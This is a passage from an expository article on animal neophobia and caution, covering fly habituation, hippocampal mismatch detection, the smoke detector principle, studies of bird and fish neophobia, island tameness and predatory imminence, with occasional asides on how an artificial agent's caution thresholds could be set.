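If β is positive, the fly becomes more likely to cross with each visit. With invented values of −3 for β₀ and 0.05 for β, the chance of crossing is about 5% at the start and 50% at the 60th visit. Two numbers and a counter can therefore produce a gradual loss of caution, although a formula that fits a fly's behaviour does not show how the fly produces it.

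Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the flies remember where they have been or detect scent they left on the floor during earlier visits. They add that mice behave similarly at doorways, and that anyone who doubts that the flies' behaviour involves cognition should also doubt that the mice's does.

It is also unclear how much of the delay was due to caution. In preliminary trials, flies at first preferred whichever arena held the fruit, so part of the change may have occurred because the apple, by then up to three days old, had become less attractive. The flies were also newly emerged and may have roamed more as they matured. A comparison with older flies and fresh fruit would help separate these possibilities.

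### What a rule for relaxing caution has to specify

A designer could give an agent a counter like the one in the flies' formula, so that each harmless encounter made it a little less careful, but would have to decide what the counter applies to. Suppose a program has safely run a command 30 times in a test folder. If the counter applies to the command alone, the program will be no more careful in a folder that holds the only copy of somebody's work. Tying the counter to every detail of the setting as well would mean the program hardly ever became less careful, because some detail will always have changed. The chicks' behaviour suggests a compromise in which caution falls in a new setting in proportion to what it shares with the familiar one. The designer still has to choose the features that are relevant to harm, since whether a backup exists matters more than the folder's name.

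The rule must also determine how quickly alarm returns. In the Pearce-Hall rule, a single rate, g, controls how fast attention both falls and rises. When g is 0.5, attention falls to 0.03 after five harmless exposures, and one shock raises it to 0.52. When g is 0.1, the same fall takes 33 exposures, but one shock raises attention only to 0.13. An agent that should relax slowly and become alarmed quickly therefore needs two rates. With a rate of 0.1 after harmless exposures and 0.9 after harmful ones, a single shock would bring attention back to about 0.9.

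Even if alarm returns quickly, it returns only after the first harm, which is too late if that harm cannot be undone. For actions that could cause irreversible harm, the designer could set a minimum level of caution that holds however many harmless encounters the agent has had. The agent could also become cautious again about familiar things after an unrelated shock, as Stahlman's crabs did in response to the long, loud noise. This would sometimes make the agent cautious before a danger did any damage, but it would also cause more false alarms.

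## The hippocampus as a detector of broken expectations (from 1967)

Sokolov's explanation of habituation requires some part of the brain to store a record of past stimulation and compare new input with it. From the late 1960s several researchers argued that the hippocampus does this. In 1967 the psychologist Robert Douglas proposed that it filters out stimuli that predict no reward, so that they no longer affect behaviour. Others suggested that it detects when events differ from what the animal expected. Jeffrey Gray built his theory of anxiety on this idea, proposing that a broken expectation makes the animal stop and pay attention.

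The theories disagree about where in the hippocampus the comparison happens. Sensory information reaches the hippocampus through the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. One route then runs through the dentate gyrus, CA3, CA1 and the subiculum, in that order. A shorter route goes straight to CA1, which therefore receives both the direct signal and the version processed by CA3.

### Neurons that stop responding to a tone

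Around 1970 the Soviet physiologist Olga Vinogradova recorded from single neurons in CA3 while rabbits heard tones and clicks or saw flashing lights. As Numan (2015) recounts in *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior*, about 60% of the neurons fired less when a stimulus came and about 40% fired more. As the stimulus was repeated, both groups returned to their resting rates. A slight change in a tone's pitch or duration brought the response back. About 85% of the neurons behaved this way with several kinds of stimulus.

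Vinogradova called the neurons that fired more "novelty detectors" and those that fired less "identity detectors". In her account, the identity detectors are active as long as events match expectations, and their activity keeps the brain from registering a stimulus as new. An unfamiliar stimulus silences them, and the brain can then form a memory of it.

Neurons in CA1 also habituated. But when Vinogradova cut the fibres that connect CA3 to CA1, the CA1 neurons stopped habituating and their responses to familiar stimuli grew, according to Kätzel, Wolff and colleagues (2020) in *Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia*. Input from CA3 had therefore been reducing CA1's response to familiar stimuli, and the neurons had not simply tired. That input could be a stored expectation, although cutting a major pathway also disturbs CA1 in other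 ways.

A genetic experiment on mice disturbs the circuit less. Mice that lack GluA1, part of one type of receptor for the messenger glutamate, stay far more active than normal mice in a new enclosure. In *Hippocampal–prefrontal coherence mediates working memory and selective attention at distinct frequency bands*, researchers restored GluA1 only in CA3 and its small neighbour CA2. These mice were not reliably more active than normal mice over five minutes in a new enclosure.

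### How Gray reached the hippocampus through drugs

Gray started from drugs, and in 1970 he compared the effects of sodium amylobarbitone, the barbiturate that Miller had given his rats, with those of damage to the hippocampus or to the nearby septum, which sends fibres into the hippocampus. The effects were similar, though McNaughton (2022), in *Neuropsychological Theory as a Basis for Clinical Translation of Animal Models*, notes that Gray based the comparison on only a few behavioural experiments.

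The most important similarity for Gray's theory was that barbiturates and hippocampal damage both weakened passive avoidance but spared simple active avoidance. In passive avoidance, an animal avoids harm by not doing something, such as not returning to a spot where it received a shock. In active avoidance, it has to do something, such as run to another compartment when a warning sounds. If the drugs and the damage had merely made the animals less afraid, both kinds of avoidance should have weakened. Gray concluded that they affected a system for holding back actions.

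The septum also controls the hippocampal theta rhythm, a regular electrical wave of roughly 3 to 12 cycles a second. Gray proposed that barbiturates reduce anxiety by impairing this rhythm. In 1978 McNaughton and a colleague published a way to test drugs for this effect. They stimulated a rat's reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, to produce theta in the hippocampus, and measured whether a drug changed the rhythm. According to *Frequency matters*, every drug tested so far that works against generalised anxiety disorder lowers the frequency of this theta, despite wide differences in the drugs' chemistry, while antipsychotic drugs do not lower it.

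New classes of anti-anxiety drug have appeared since Gray's first proposal. McNaughton lists benzodiazepines, buspirone (which acts on a serotonin receptor), drugs that block the reuptake of serotonin, pregabalin (which acts on calcium channels) and ketamine. McNaughton, who is a co-author of the theory, reports that the theta test has produced no false positives or false negatives in 40 years. That is an unusual record for a drug test in animals. The elevated plus maze, another animal test, does not reliably detect drugs that act on serotonin.

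A test can predict which drugs will work without measuring what makes an animal anxious. Benzodiazepines and buspirone also make rats worse at finding a hidden platform in a pool of water, so they disturb spatial learning as well as caution. In *Anxious and Nonanxious Mice Show Similar Hippocampal Sensory Evoked Oscillations*, mouse strains with different levels of anxiety had similar hippocampal rhythms. The mice were anaesthetised, which limits the comparison, but the result fits other recent doubts about a direct link between theta frequency and anxiety.

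### Gray's comparator of 1982

In a 1982 monograph, Gray proposed that these drugs disturb how the hippocampus compares what an animal expects with what it meets. As a rat runs along its usual path, its brain predicts what it will meet next from the present scene, the movement it is about to make and past experience. After the rat moves, information about what it has met arrives through the entorhinal cortex. The subiculum, where Gray placed the comparator, checks the event against the prediction.

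If what the rat perceives matches what it expected, it carries on. If not, an error signal goes to the regions that plan movement, probably in the prefrontal cortex, which halt the current action. The rat then attends to whatever broke the expectation. A block of wood on the path would therefore stop the rat even if nothing like it had ever harmed the rat.

A rat with a broken comparator should persist with actions that no longer work, because no error signal stops it. Numan, who published a similar theory in 1978, reports that animals of several species do this after damage to the septum or hippocampus. But they usually stop in time if a cue in their surroundings signals when to stop.

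One task rewards an animal for pressing a lever only if it has waited long enough since its last press. Rats and cats with this damage press too soon, but they hold back normally when an external signal marks the end of the wait. Numan argues that the animals can still stop themselves but have lost a way of checking their actions against their intentions. Gray had explained the early presses as a problem with the demand to respond or not respond. The signal experiments support Numan's explanation over Gray's, and they suggest that noticing an error and stopping an action depend on different parts of the brain.

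### The comparison between CA3 and CA1

John Lisman and Anthony Grace proposed a different circuit in 2005. In their account, CA3 uses memory to supply a prediction, and CA1 compares it with input from the cortex. If the two differ, a signal travels through the subiculum and nucleus accumbens to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region whose neurons release dopamine. Some of this dopamine reaches the hippocampus, where it helps the animal remember the event. Vinogradova's last paper on the subject, published in 2001, had placed the comparison in CA3 instead.

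The theories also differ on what a mismatch does. In Gray's theory it interrupts behaviour, while in Lisman and Grace's it improves memory. Both could be true, since one signal can have several effects. But evidence that the hippocampus detects mismatches would not by itself show that it makes an animal cautious.

Colin Lever and colleagues found that when rats explored a new environment, CA1 neurons fired later in each theta cycle than usual, but neurons in the subiculum did not. Numan takes this as evidence for a comparator in CA1 and against Gray's choice of the subiculum. The evidence is only moderately strong, because a rat in a wholly unfamiliar place has few specific expectations to break. A computational model from 2026, *Dynamic Updating of Cognitive Maps via Traces of Experience in the Subiculum*, puts a comparison back in the subiculum. In the model, a simulated rat explores a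 square metre in which barriers appear and disappear, and neurons in the subiculum receive both the current scene and a remembered one from CA1. The model shows that such a circuit could work, but it doesn't show that rats have one.

In *The emergence of a novel CA1 spatial map requires direct entorhinal input*, Chadney, Guardamagna and colleagues (2026) interfered with the proposed comparison by using light to silence the direct path from the entorhinal cortex to CA1 in seven mice. Four control mice received the same light but lacked the protein that makes the fibres respond to it. Many CA1 neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and those spots normally change when the animal enters a new environment.

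The silencing made no difference in a familiar enclosure. In a new one, 23.4% of place cells in the silenced mice kept firing patterns similar to their old ones, compared with 8% in the controls. The resulting map combined features of both enclosures, and it persisted when the mice returned to the new enclosure without silencing. In the controls, CA1 neurons fired in bursts more often during the first minute in the new enclosure, but this increase did not occur in the silenced mice.

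In two of the silenced mice the researchers also recorded from CA3, where place cells rearranged normally. CA1 therefore seems to need sensory input as well as input from CA3 to register that a place is new, much as Lisman and Grace's circuit requires. The study is a preprint with few animals, and the silencing may have been incomplete. It also studied maps, so it does not show whether a mouse with a faulty map is less careful in a new place.

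### Something new and something unexpected

Absolute novelty and violated expectation are different things, although people often use the words "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably. As *The Neural Blueprint of Novelty* explains, surprise depends on what was expected in the circumstances. A common measure of it is

surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the animal had given to the event. A count of past encounters is enough to measure novelty, but surprise requires a prediction.

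Marianne Fyhn and colleagues separated novelty from broken expectation in rats. They recorded from neurons in CA1 while training rats to find an escape platform in a ring-shaped pool. Once the rats had learned where the platform was, the neurons were fairly quiet. When the researchers moved the platform, the neurons fired more as the rats found it in its new place. But when the platform moved on every trial, firing did not rise. So a new location produced the response only when it contradicted an expectation the rat had already formed.

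Some invented probabilities show why. If a rat is 98% sure of the platform's usual place, finding it elsewhere has a probability of 0.02 and a surprise of about 5.6 bits. In a second pool, where the platform moves at random among eight places, each place has a probability of 1/8 and the surprise is 3 bits on every trial. A rat in that pool can't predict the platform's position, but it is never more surprised than usual. The CA1 neurons may respond only when surprise exceeds its usual level. Later theorists linked this distinction between usual and higher-than-usual surprise to the chemical messenger norepinephrine.

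Dharshan Kumaran and Eleanor Maguire looked for the same distinction in people. As Gross (2006) explains in *How the Human Brain Detects Unexpected Events*, volunteers in a brain scanner saw pictures of four objects one after another, then saw them again in the same order, in an entirely new order, or in a half-new order with only the last two objects swapped. The researchers used nearly 1,000 images so that each person saw each object only twice.

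Activity in the hippocampus rose when the third object in the half-new order was not the one that should have come next. The entirely new order produced no more activity there than the repeated one. Activity in the entorhinal cortex fitted a more general response to new sequences. Kumaran and Maguire propose that the first two objects in the half-new order lead people to expect the rest, while an entirely new order creates no expectation to break. This assumes that people recall a sequence from its beginning. The entirely new order would also surprise someone who had learned only which object followed which.

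Expectations also come from general knowledge. In *Hippocampal mismatch signals are based on episodic memories and not schematic knowledge*, Varga, Raykov and colleagues (2025) showed people short films of everyday activities in which one action was either ordinary or odd. In one film, somebody put either clothes or flowers into a washing machine. The researchers ran three experiments, with 36, 33 and 30 people, and varied what participants had seen before they entered the scanner.

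People who had seen none of the films could rely only on general knowledge. Their hippocampus responded no more to the odd actions than to the ordinary ones, although the researchers had predicted that it would. A second group had watched the ordinary versions beforehand, and their hippocampus responded strongly to the odd actions. A third group had watched the odd versions, and their hippocampus responded about as strongly to an ordinary action, such as clothes going into a washing machine.

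Varga and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus compares events with memories of particular episodes. Other brain areas, involved in attention and in making sense of events, responded to flowers in a washing machine even in people who had never seen the film. The hippocampus may be able to ignore such things because these other areas already deal with them. The researchers thought it unlikely that the hippocampus was simply responding to footage people had not seen before, because the response was no larger in the second experiment, where the action was also odd by everyday standards.

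The midbrain results fit poorly with Lisman and Grace's account. The midbrain region that contains the dopamine neurons responded to odd actions in the first two experiments, even though the hippocampus did not respond in one of them. In the third experiment, the hippocampus responded but the midbrain showed no reliable difference. If the hippocampus were the main source of the dopamine signal, both regions should have responded in the same experiments. But scanners measure blood flow, not dopamine, so the experiments could have missed a weaker link between the two regions.

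### Whether a mismatch produces caution

There is good evidence that the hippocampus helps animals notice broken expectations. Barkus, McHugh and colleagues (2010), in *Hippocampal NMDA receptors and anxiety*, describe an experiment in which rats learned that a steady light followed a tone and a flashing light followed a clicking sound. The rats gradually stopped turning towards the lights. When the experimenters swapped the sounds, healthy rats turned towards the lights again, but rats with hippocampal damage did not. Every sound and light was familiar, so only the new pairings could have drawn the healthy rats' attention.

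Turning to look at a light shows the attention that Gray's theory predicts, but not avoidance. The best evidence that the hippocampus also restrains animals comes from the elevated plus maze, where rats with hippocampal damage go onto the open arms more, as rats do on benzodiazepines. This effect depends on the ventral half of the hippocampus. Damage there reduces anxiety but leaves spatial learning intact, while dorsal damage impairs spatial learning without reducing anxiety. Kätzel and colleagues note that most rodent recordings of signals related to novelty and salience come from the dorsal half. Researchers have therefore mostly seen mismatch signals in a different part of the hippocampus from the one whose loss makes rats bolder. The two halves communicate, so the dorsal half may detect the mismatch and the ventral half help to act on it, but detection and restraint would still be separate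 steps.

The mismatch signal also does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones. In *The cognitive nuances of surprising events*, unexpected stimuli made some neurons in a rodent's dorsal CA1 fire more and others fire less. These stimuli included an unexpected reward. Of the main type of neuron there, 71% responded to more than one kind of surprise. Barkus and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study in which coloured lights told people whether to expect painful heat on the hand. The hippocampus and the cortex next to it became active both when pain came unexpectedly and when expected pain did not come.

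Behavior after a broken expectation varies. Kumaran and Maguire's volunteers reacted markedly more slowly in the half-new order, which looks like a mild form of Gray's interruption but could be distraction. The mice without GluA1, which failed to get used to a new enclosure, ran about more than normal mice. If their brains were still treating the enclosure as new, the novelty made them more active rather than more hesitant.

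Dopamine does not determine what the animal will do either. In one experiment that Kätzel and colleagues list, silencing the ventral hippocampus on one side of the brain prevented the rise in dopamine that a new place normally causes on that side, but the animals explored as much as before. The other side may have been enough to keep them exploring. In another experiment, inhibiting the ventral hippocampus did reduce movement in a new place.

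Making the hippocampus more active does not clearly produce caution. Taylor, Renström and colleagues (2025), in *Too Little and Too Much*, gave rats a drug that blocks inhibition in either the dorsal or the ventral half of the hippocampus, then offered them a familiar object and a new one. The rats spent less time than usual on the new object, which could equally reflect caution or confusion. Many of the rats given the drug in the ventral half also had tremors and other seizure-related signs, and reducing activity in the dorsal half also made rats worse at the task.

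A mismatch does not reliably improve memory either. Varga and colleagues found that people correctly recalled expected and unexpected actions about equally often. In the first two experiments, they also made more errors about the unexpected ones, and some remembered only that something strange had gone into the machine. When other researchers used some of the same films with a recognition test, people remembered the unexpected actions better.

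Wallace and Barnett's black rats did not hesitate when one object replaced another, which is a further difficulty for the view that every mismatch causes avoidance. If the rats remembered the old object, the new one contradicted a specific memory on the first day of changes. But they may not have stored the old object's shape, and the experiment cannot settle this because Wallace and Barnett recorded behaviour and not brain activity.

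An agent that stopped whenever its predictions failed would stop as readily for an unexpected reward as for a threat, because the prediction error in an artificial world model measures how wrong the forecast was, not how harmful the event might be. The agent would need a second mechanism to decide whether to hold back, look closer or carry on. Gray and McNaughton came to a related view of animals, and in 2000 they revised the theory so that conflict between goals, rather than mismatch alone, triggers inhibition.

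## Why evolution favours false alarms about new things (from 1983)

An animal that stops at every mismatch will stop for many harmless things. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the animal loses by stopping. Suppose it loses 1 unit of whatever matters to its survival and breeding when it pauses, and 1,000 units when it walks into an unrecognised danger. The expected loss from not pausing is then 1,000 multiplied by the chance of danger, so pausing is better whenever that chance exceeds 1 in 1,000.

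Suppose 1 new thing in 500 is dangerous, and an animal loses 1 unit of fitness each time it pauses at something new and 1,000 each time it meets a danger without pausing. Over 10,000 new things, an animal that always pauses loses 10,000 units, while one that never pauses meets 20 dangers and loses 20,000. The cautious animal does better even though 9,980 of its pauses are false alarms.

### The smoke detector principle

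The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse named this argument after the household alarm, which people tolerate when it goes off over burnt toast because a less sensitive one might stay silent in a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the rule as:

respond when p > CR/CD

where p is the probability of danger, CR is the cost of responding and CD is the cost of failing to respond when the danger is real. If fleeing costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000, an animal should flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of its flights will be false alarms. Strictly, that figure applies to noises right at the threshold. The animal also flees from noises that sound much more like a lion, and fewer of those alarms are false.

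The rule assumes that fleeing gives complete protection. If fleeing only halved the chance of harm, the threshold would double to 2%. In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied related reasoning to human judgement in their error management theory. They proposed that some apparent errors may persist because the opposite error would do more harm.

### What better information changes

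Signal detection theory separates how well an animal can tell danger from safety from how readily it responds. Dangerous things tend to give stronger evidence of danger than harmless things do, but the two ranges overlap. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the animal responds. Nesse's rule becomes:

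respond when L > (1 − p)/p × CR/(CD − CR)

p is the chance of danger before the animal looks, and L is how many times more likely the evidence is if the thing is dangerous than if it is harmless. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed danger does 1,000, and p is 1%, the right-hand side is about 0.1. The animal should then pause even when the evidence is nine times more likely if the thing is harmless.

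If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width and d′ is 2, this animal pauses at 56% of harmless things and 98% of dangerous ones. If d′ is 3, it pauses at 23% of harmless things and 99% of dangerous ones. Even then, about 96% of its pauses are false alarms, because danger is rare.

A rat in the stretched attend posture is gathering this kind of information, but this takes time. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts an example from Nesse and colleagues in which an impala hears a sound too loud to be a mouse but not clearly a lion. It could investigate, but by the time it knew what made the sound, it might be too late to run.

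Comparing the losses from false alarms and missed threats can justify almost any amount of caution unless those losses are known. The comparison also needs a value for p. An animal has little direct evidence about something it has never met, but it can draw on how dangerous its surroundings have been. Crane, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *An ecological framework of neophobia*, argue that failing to respond to new threats is harmful when risk and uncertainty are high, and that animals avoid these failures by lowering their threshold for responding. Researchers can test this by comparing animals from safer and more dangerous places.

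### Three hypotheses about where caution pays

In 1983 the ornithologist Russell Greenberg proposed that neophobia helps keep some species specialised. According to his neophobia threshold hypothesis, a bird that avoids unfamiliar things tries few new foods and places, so its diet and habitat stay narrow. Specialists should therefore be more neophobic than generalists.

Greenberg and Claudia Mettke-Hofmann later proposed the dangerous niche hypothesis, which holds that neophobia protects animals from dangers they cannot yet identify. It predicts more neophobia in animals that use riskier or less familiar habitats.

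The risk allocation hypothesis, which Steven Lima and Peter Bednekoff published in 1999, starts from the need to eat. If an animal has to feed for six hours a day and predators are around for two, it can hide until they leave. If they are around for 20 hours, only four safe hours remain, so it must feed for at least two hours in danger or starve.

The last two hypotheses make different predictions about animals that live with almost constant danger. The dangerous niche hypothesis predicts that these animals will be the most cautious. The risk allocation hypothesis predicts that they will respond less to each danger than animals that seldom meet one, because they cannot keep waiting for danger to pass. *Foraging, Fear and Behavioral Variation in a Traplining Hummingbird* reports that hummingbirds kept feeding, though less efficiently, in the presence of an ant that could bite them. This fits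 the risk allocation hypothesis, but a proper test would compare animals with different histories of danger.

### Neophobia in 136 species of bird

*A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of species so far, and it bears on the first two hypotheses. The researchers tested 1,439 birds from 136 species at laboratories, zoos and field sites in 24 countries. Each bird took the novel object test and its control trial, usually on separate days. The object was a third to half the size of the bird, partly shiny, and coloured blue, yellow, green and red, with nothing on it that looked like eyes. The researchers timed how long each bird took to touch the food. Some birds repeated the test about every two weeks, and each bird's responses were fairly consistent.

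The table shows each factor's estimated effect on the extra delay the object caused, after allowing for the other factors and for how closely the species are related.

| Factor | Change in extra delay (seconds) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more category of food in the diet | −62 | −109 to −13 |
| Non-migratory instead of migratory | −136 | −275 to −6 |
| Frequent use of human-modified habitat | +97 | −12 to +211 |
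| One more type of habitat used | −4 | −42 to +39 |
| Year-round territory instead of none | −81 | −310 to +141 |
| Greater body mass (logarithmic scale) | −5 | −67 to +51 |

Only the intervals for diet and migration exclude zero. The diet estimate implies that a species that eats five categories of food would hesitate about four minutes less than a species that eats one. This supports the neophobia threshold hypothesis, but the comparison cannot show whether caution keeps diets narrow or narrow diets make caution worthwhile. Miller and colleagues accept both possibilities. The false-alarm argument would also predict this result, since a strange object is more likely to be edible to a bird that eats many things, so that bird loses more by avoiding it.

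The migration result supports the dangerous niche hypothesis, but less securely. Its interval almost reaches zero, and the researchers tested eight factors. If none had a real effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual significance threshold about a third of the time. Migration is also only an indirect measure of danger.

Earlier fieldwork makes the result more believable. Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues (2013) changed the natural surroundings of six closely related species and found more neophobia in the migrants than in the residents (*Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic*). Those birds were wild, whereas about 90% of the birds in the larger study were captive. In the larger study's first round, 35% of birds never touched the food while the object was there, so the effects measured in seconds probably depend partly on trial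 length.

Company had reassured Forkman's gerbils, but it did not reassure the birds. When Miller and colleagues analysed the raw times instead of the differences, the object delayed birds more if they were tested with others, perhaps because each was waiting for another to go first.

### Making fish neophobic in three days

Experimenters can test whether danger causes neophobia by changing how dangerous an animal's surroundings seem, whereas differences between species cannot show that it does. *The propensity for re-triggered predation fear in a prey fish* describes doing this by making prey vulnerable to attack or exposing them to cues from predator attacks. Brown, Ferrari and colleagues (2013) used this approach in *Phenotypically plastic neophobia* to study how prey respond to unfamiliar smells.

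*Local predation risk shapes spatial and foraging neophobia patterns in Trinidadian guppies*, by Elvidge, Chuard and Brown, summarises earlier findings that three days of high risk were enough to make guppies, young cichlids and wood frog tadpoles respond more fearfully to unfamiliar smells. More intense background risk produced stronger and longer-lasting neophobia. These animals seem to adjust their threshold for alarm within days, whereas natural selection would take generations to change it.

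Elvidge and colleagues then tested wild guppies in three streams with high, intermediate and low predation. They placed a plastic feeding arena containing unfamiliar food in the water and released one of three liquids: an alarm cue from injured guppies, lemon extract or plain stream water. In the low-predation stream, guppies were slow to enter and feed only when they smelled the alarm cue. In the high-predation stream, they were slow with all three liquids, and the alarm cue made no significant difference. Results in the intermediate-predation stream fell between these two.

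The dangerous niche hypothesis predicts this result. But the study had only one stream at each level of danger, and the streams may differ in other ways. It also had no trial with a familiar feeding place, so the fish in the dangerous stream may have been slower to feed anywhere.

The laboratory results do not have this problem, and they too favour the dangerous niche hypothesis over risk allocation in explaining how animals respond to new things. They do not refute risk allocation, because three days of danger may not have been long enough to force the animals to feed despite it. Prey might also save feeding time by ignoring familiar threats while remaining wary of new ones.

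Dorfman and colleagues cite evidence that the added caution helps. Fish exposed to predator cues early in life, while in captivity, survived better after release into the wild. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* reports a similar benefit for tadpoles exposed to risk before hatching. Its explanation is that prey can learn to recognise a predator only if they survive their first encounters with it, and neophobia may help them do so.

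The same setting does harm when conditions improve. Crane and colleagues suggest that animals whose surroundings suddenly become safe may keep overreacting, which they call maladaptive defensive carry-over.

### How caution disappears when danger does

Charles Darwin found the birds on Saint Paul's Rocks, off Brazil, so unafraid that he thought he could have killed any number of them with his geological hammer, according to Scientific American's *Docile Island Animals Face Invader Threat*. He suspected that animals on remote islands had lost their wariness because they had few predators.

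Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, tested this idea with published data on 66 lizard species. They compared how close a person walking at a steady speed could get before the lizard ran. Island species let people come closer than mainland species did, and closer still on more remote islands. Among the island species, remoteness, body length and the person's walking speed together explained about 65% of the variation in this distance. This is evidence about wariness in general, since running from an approaching person differs from avoiding a new object.

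Remote islands differ from the mainland in more than their predators. *Wild crickets can adjust escaping speed under varying predation cues* describes a more direct test, in which researchers established lizard populations on eight small islands, some with a ground predator and some without, and the lizards explored more where there was no predator. According to innovations-report's *Predators and Isolation Shape the Evolution of ‘Island Tameness,’ Providing Conservation Insights*, wall lizards on 37 Greek islands fled sooner where there were more kinds of predator, and later on islands that had been isolated longer.

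Island life does not always make animals tame. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, 58% of the lizards that researchers chased on seven islands escaped, compared with 14% on the mainland peninsula. The researchers suggest that heavy specimen collecting may have made the island lizards wary, which would mean people had replaced the missing predators.

Tame animals are vulnerable when a predator arrives. *What Need for Speed?* reports that more than 60% of recent recorded extinctions occurred on islands, and attributes at least 48 extinctions of island species to feral cats. Generations without predators may have removed these animals' general caution towards new things as well as their specific defences, so neophobia may not protect them even though cats are new to them. *From tameness to wariness* adds that native prey may fail to recognise an introduced predator.

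Some prey can learn that a new predator is dangerous. In *Widespread learned predator recognition to an alien predator across populations*, researchers left tadpoles overnight in water with the scent of an introduced crayfish, and for half the groups they added alarm cues from injured tadpoles. Tadpoles from many populations learned from the paired scents to treat the crayfish as a danger. In the wild, tadpoles can learn this way only after others have been injured.

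Caution also declines under domestication. Dorfman and colleagues note that domesticated rats and birds were less neophobic than wild ones even when both were reared in the same captive conditions, so the difference is probably innate. They attribute it to the safety of captivity, where exploring carries little risk. Breeders may also have contributed by choosing calm animals. In the 2025 bird study, domestication had no clear effect on the difference scores, although the researchers report, based on the raw times, that domesticated birds were less neophobic.

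### Setting the threshold without the deaths

Guppies don't need to calculate CR/CD, because natural selection has set their thresholds. Animals whose thresholds were too high died more often, and those whose thresholds were too low ate and bred less, so the survivors passed on thresholds that suited the losses their ancestors had faced. A designer who wants an artificial agent to pause before unfamiliar actions has to account for such losses in some other way, and decide whose losses count.

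Mistakes in the estimates directly change the agent's behaviour. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm and losing somebody's only copy of a file does 1,000, but the designer enters 100 for the loss. The risk threshold for pausing rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the agent goes ahead with every action whose risk lies between the two.

Training can also remove caution. In a simulator where nothing serious ever goes wrong, each pause reduces the agent's reward and never prevents a loss, so training that maximises reward will tend to remove the pauses. The resulting agent would be like an island lizard meeting its first cat. The designer could add rare, serious dangers to the training, but would then have to guess which dangers the agent will meet and how often.

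False alarms do further harm when people have to live with them. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* followed a large installation of smoke alarms in Cape Town, where cooking, smoking and steam from bathing kept setting them off. Residents gradually stopped reacting to the noise, and many households took their alarms down. Each time an agent pauses, there is a similar risk that the user will switch its caution off, so a designer who counts only the lost seconds will set the threshold for pausing too low.

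## Defences graded by how near a predator is (from 1988)

The smoke detector principle sets a threshold for responding to danger, but an animal also has to choose a response. A rat can stretch towards a threat, freeze, run or fight. In 1988 the psychologist Michael Fanselow and his colleague L. S. Lester proposed that the choice depends on how likely the animal thinks a predator is to catch and eat it. They called this perceived likelihood predatory imminence.

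According to Fanselow Lab's *Predatory Imminence Continuum*, imminence depends on distance, closeness in time, the probability of contact and the kind of predator. A gazelle, for example, flees from a lion sooner than from a hyena. Ratner's earlier scheme, summarised in *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, relied on distance, with prey freezing when a threat is far away, fleeing as it approaches and fighting if it catches them.

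Fanselow and Lester's version covers more cases but is harder to test. If imminence is whatever the animal perceives, a researcher can explain any behaviour afterwards by saying that the predator must have seemed near or far. To test it properly, researchers have to set the distance, timing or probability of the threat in advance.

### The three modes

The theory divides the continuum into three modes of defence. The table is based on *Timing and the transition between modes in the defensive behavior system* (Fanselow, Hoffman and Zhuravka, 2019).

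| Mode | Trigger | Typical behaviour in rats | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-encounter | Past experience of predators or threats | Stretched approach, fewer and larger meals, retreat to the nest | Avoid meeting a predator |
| Post-encounter | A detected predator, or a signal of imminent threat | Freezing, staying close to walls | Avoid detection and attack |
| Circa-strike | Physical contact, or a strike about to land | Screaming, jumping, darting | Survive the attack |

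Fanselow and his colleagues link these modes to anxiety, fear and panic respectively, although McNaughton objects to treating anxiety as fear of a distant threat. Fanselow's group also links the modes to different brain circuits. The amygdala triggers freezing through the lower part of the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. The upper part of that region and the neighbouring superior colliculus organise the violent movements of the circa-strike mode. *Anxiety, fear, panic* (Hoffman, Trott and colleagues, 2022) cites work on the human brain by Mobbs and colleagues to support a similar division across mammals.

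### Larger meals in a dangerous place

The best evidence for the pre-encounter mode comes from rats that lived in the experimental apparatus. Fanselow, Lester and Helmstetter (1988), in *Changes in feeding and foraging patterns as an antipredator defensive strategy*, gave each rat a safe nest and a separate feeding area with a lever and a metal grid floor. Shocks came through the grid at random times, at most 1.25 an hour, regardless of what the rat was doing.

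The rats began to eat fewer but larger meals. They spent less time at risk, received fewer shocks than they would have with their old eating habits, and maintained their weight. Shocks in a separate chamber did not change their meals, so stress alone cannot explain the result.

Rats had to press the lever a set number of times to start a meal, and their meals changed more when that number was 90 than when it was 10. An invented example shows why this makes sense. Suppose that 90 presses take two minutes, each pellet takes six seconds and the rat needs 200 pellets a day. Eating five meals instead of ten then cuts its time in the dangerous area from 40 minutes to 30. If a meal takes only 10 presses to start, the same change saves about one minute.

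*The Risky Closed Economy* (Schuessler, Zambetti and colleagues, 2020) reviews later versions of this experiment. When the feeding area was dangerous only at night, rats moved most of their foraging to the daytime. When a signal preceded each shock, their foraging hardly changed, because they could leave the area in time and so had little need for general caution.

Schuessler and colleagues also tested seven mice, which still spent less time in the feeding area during the two weeks after the shocks ended than before the shocks began. They may have remained wary, or they may have learned a quicker way to feed and kept using it.

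### Freezing and sudden flight

Once a rat detects a threat, it usually moves to a nearby wall or object and freezes there. Fanselow and colleagues explain that this works because most visual systems are best at detecting motion, and most predators attack in response to movement. But an animal cannot forage while frozen, as Texas Tech University's *How Fear Impacts Foraging* points out.

In experiments from the early 1980s, Fanselow showed how freezing gives way to flight. Rats that had received shocks in a chamber froze when he returned them to it the next day. A new three-quarter-second shock ended the freezing at once, and the rats ran, turned and reared. A sudden combination of light, sound and vibration had a similar effect without causing pain. Fanselow and colleagues suggest that rats stay frozen until something around them changes abruptly, which may mean the predator has begun its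 attack.

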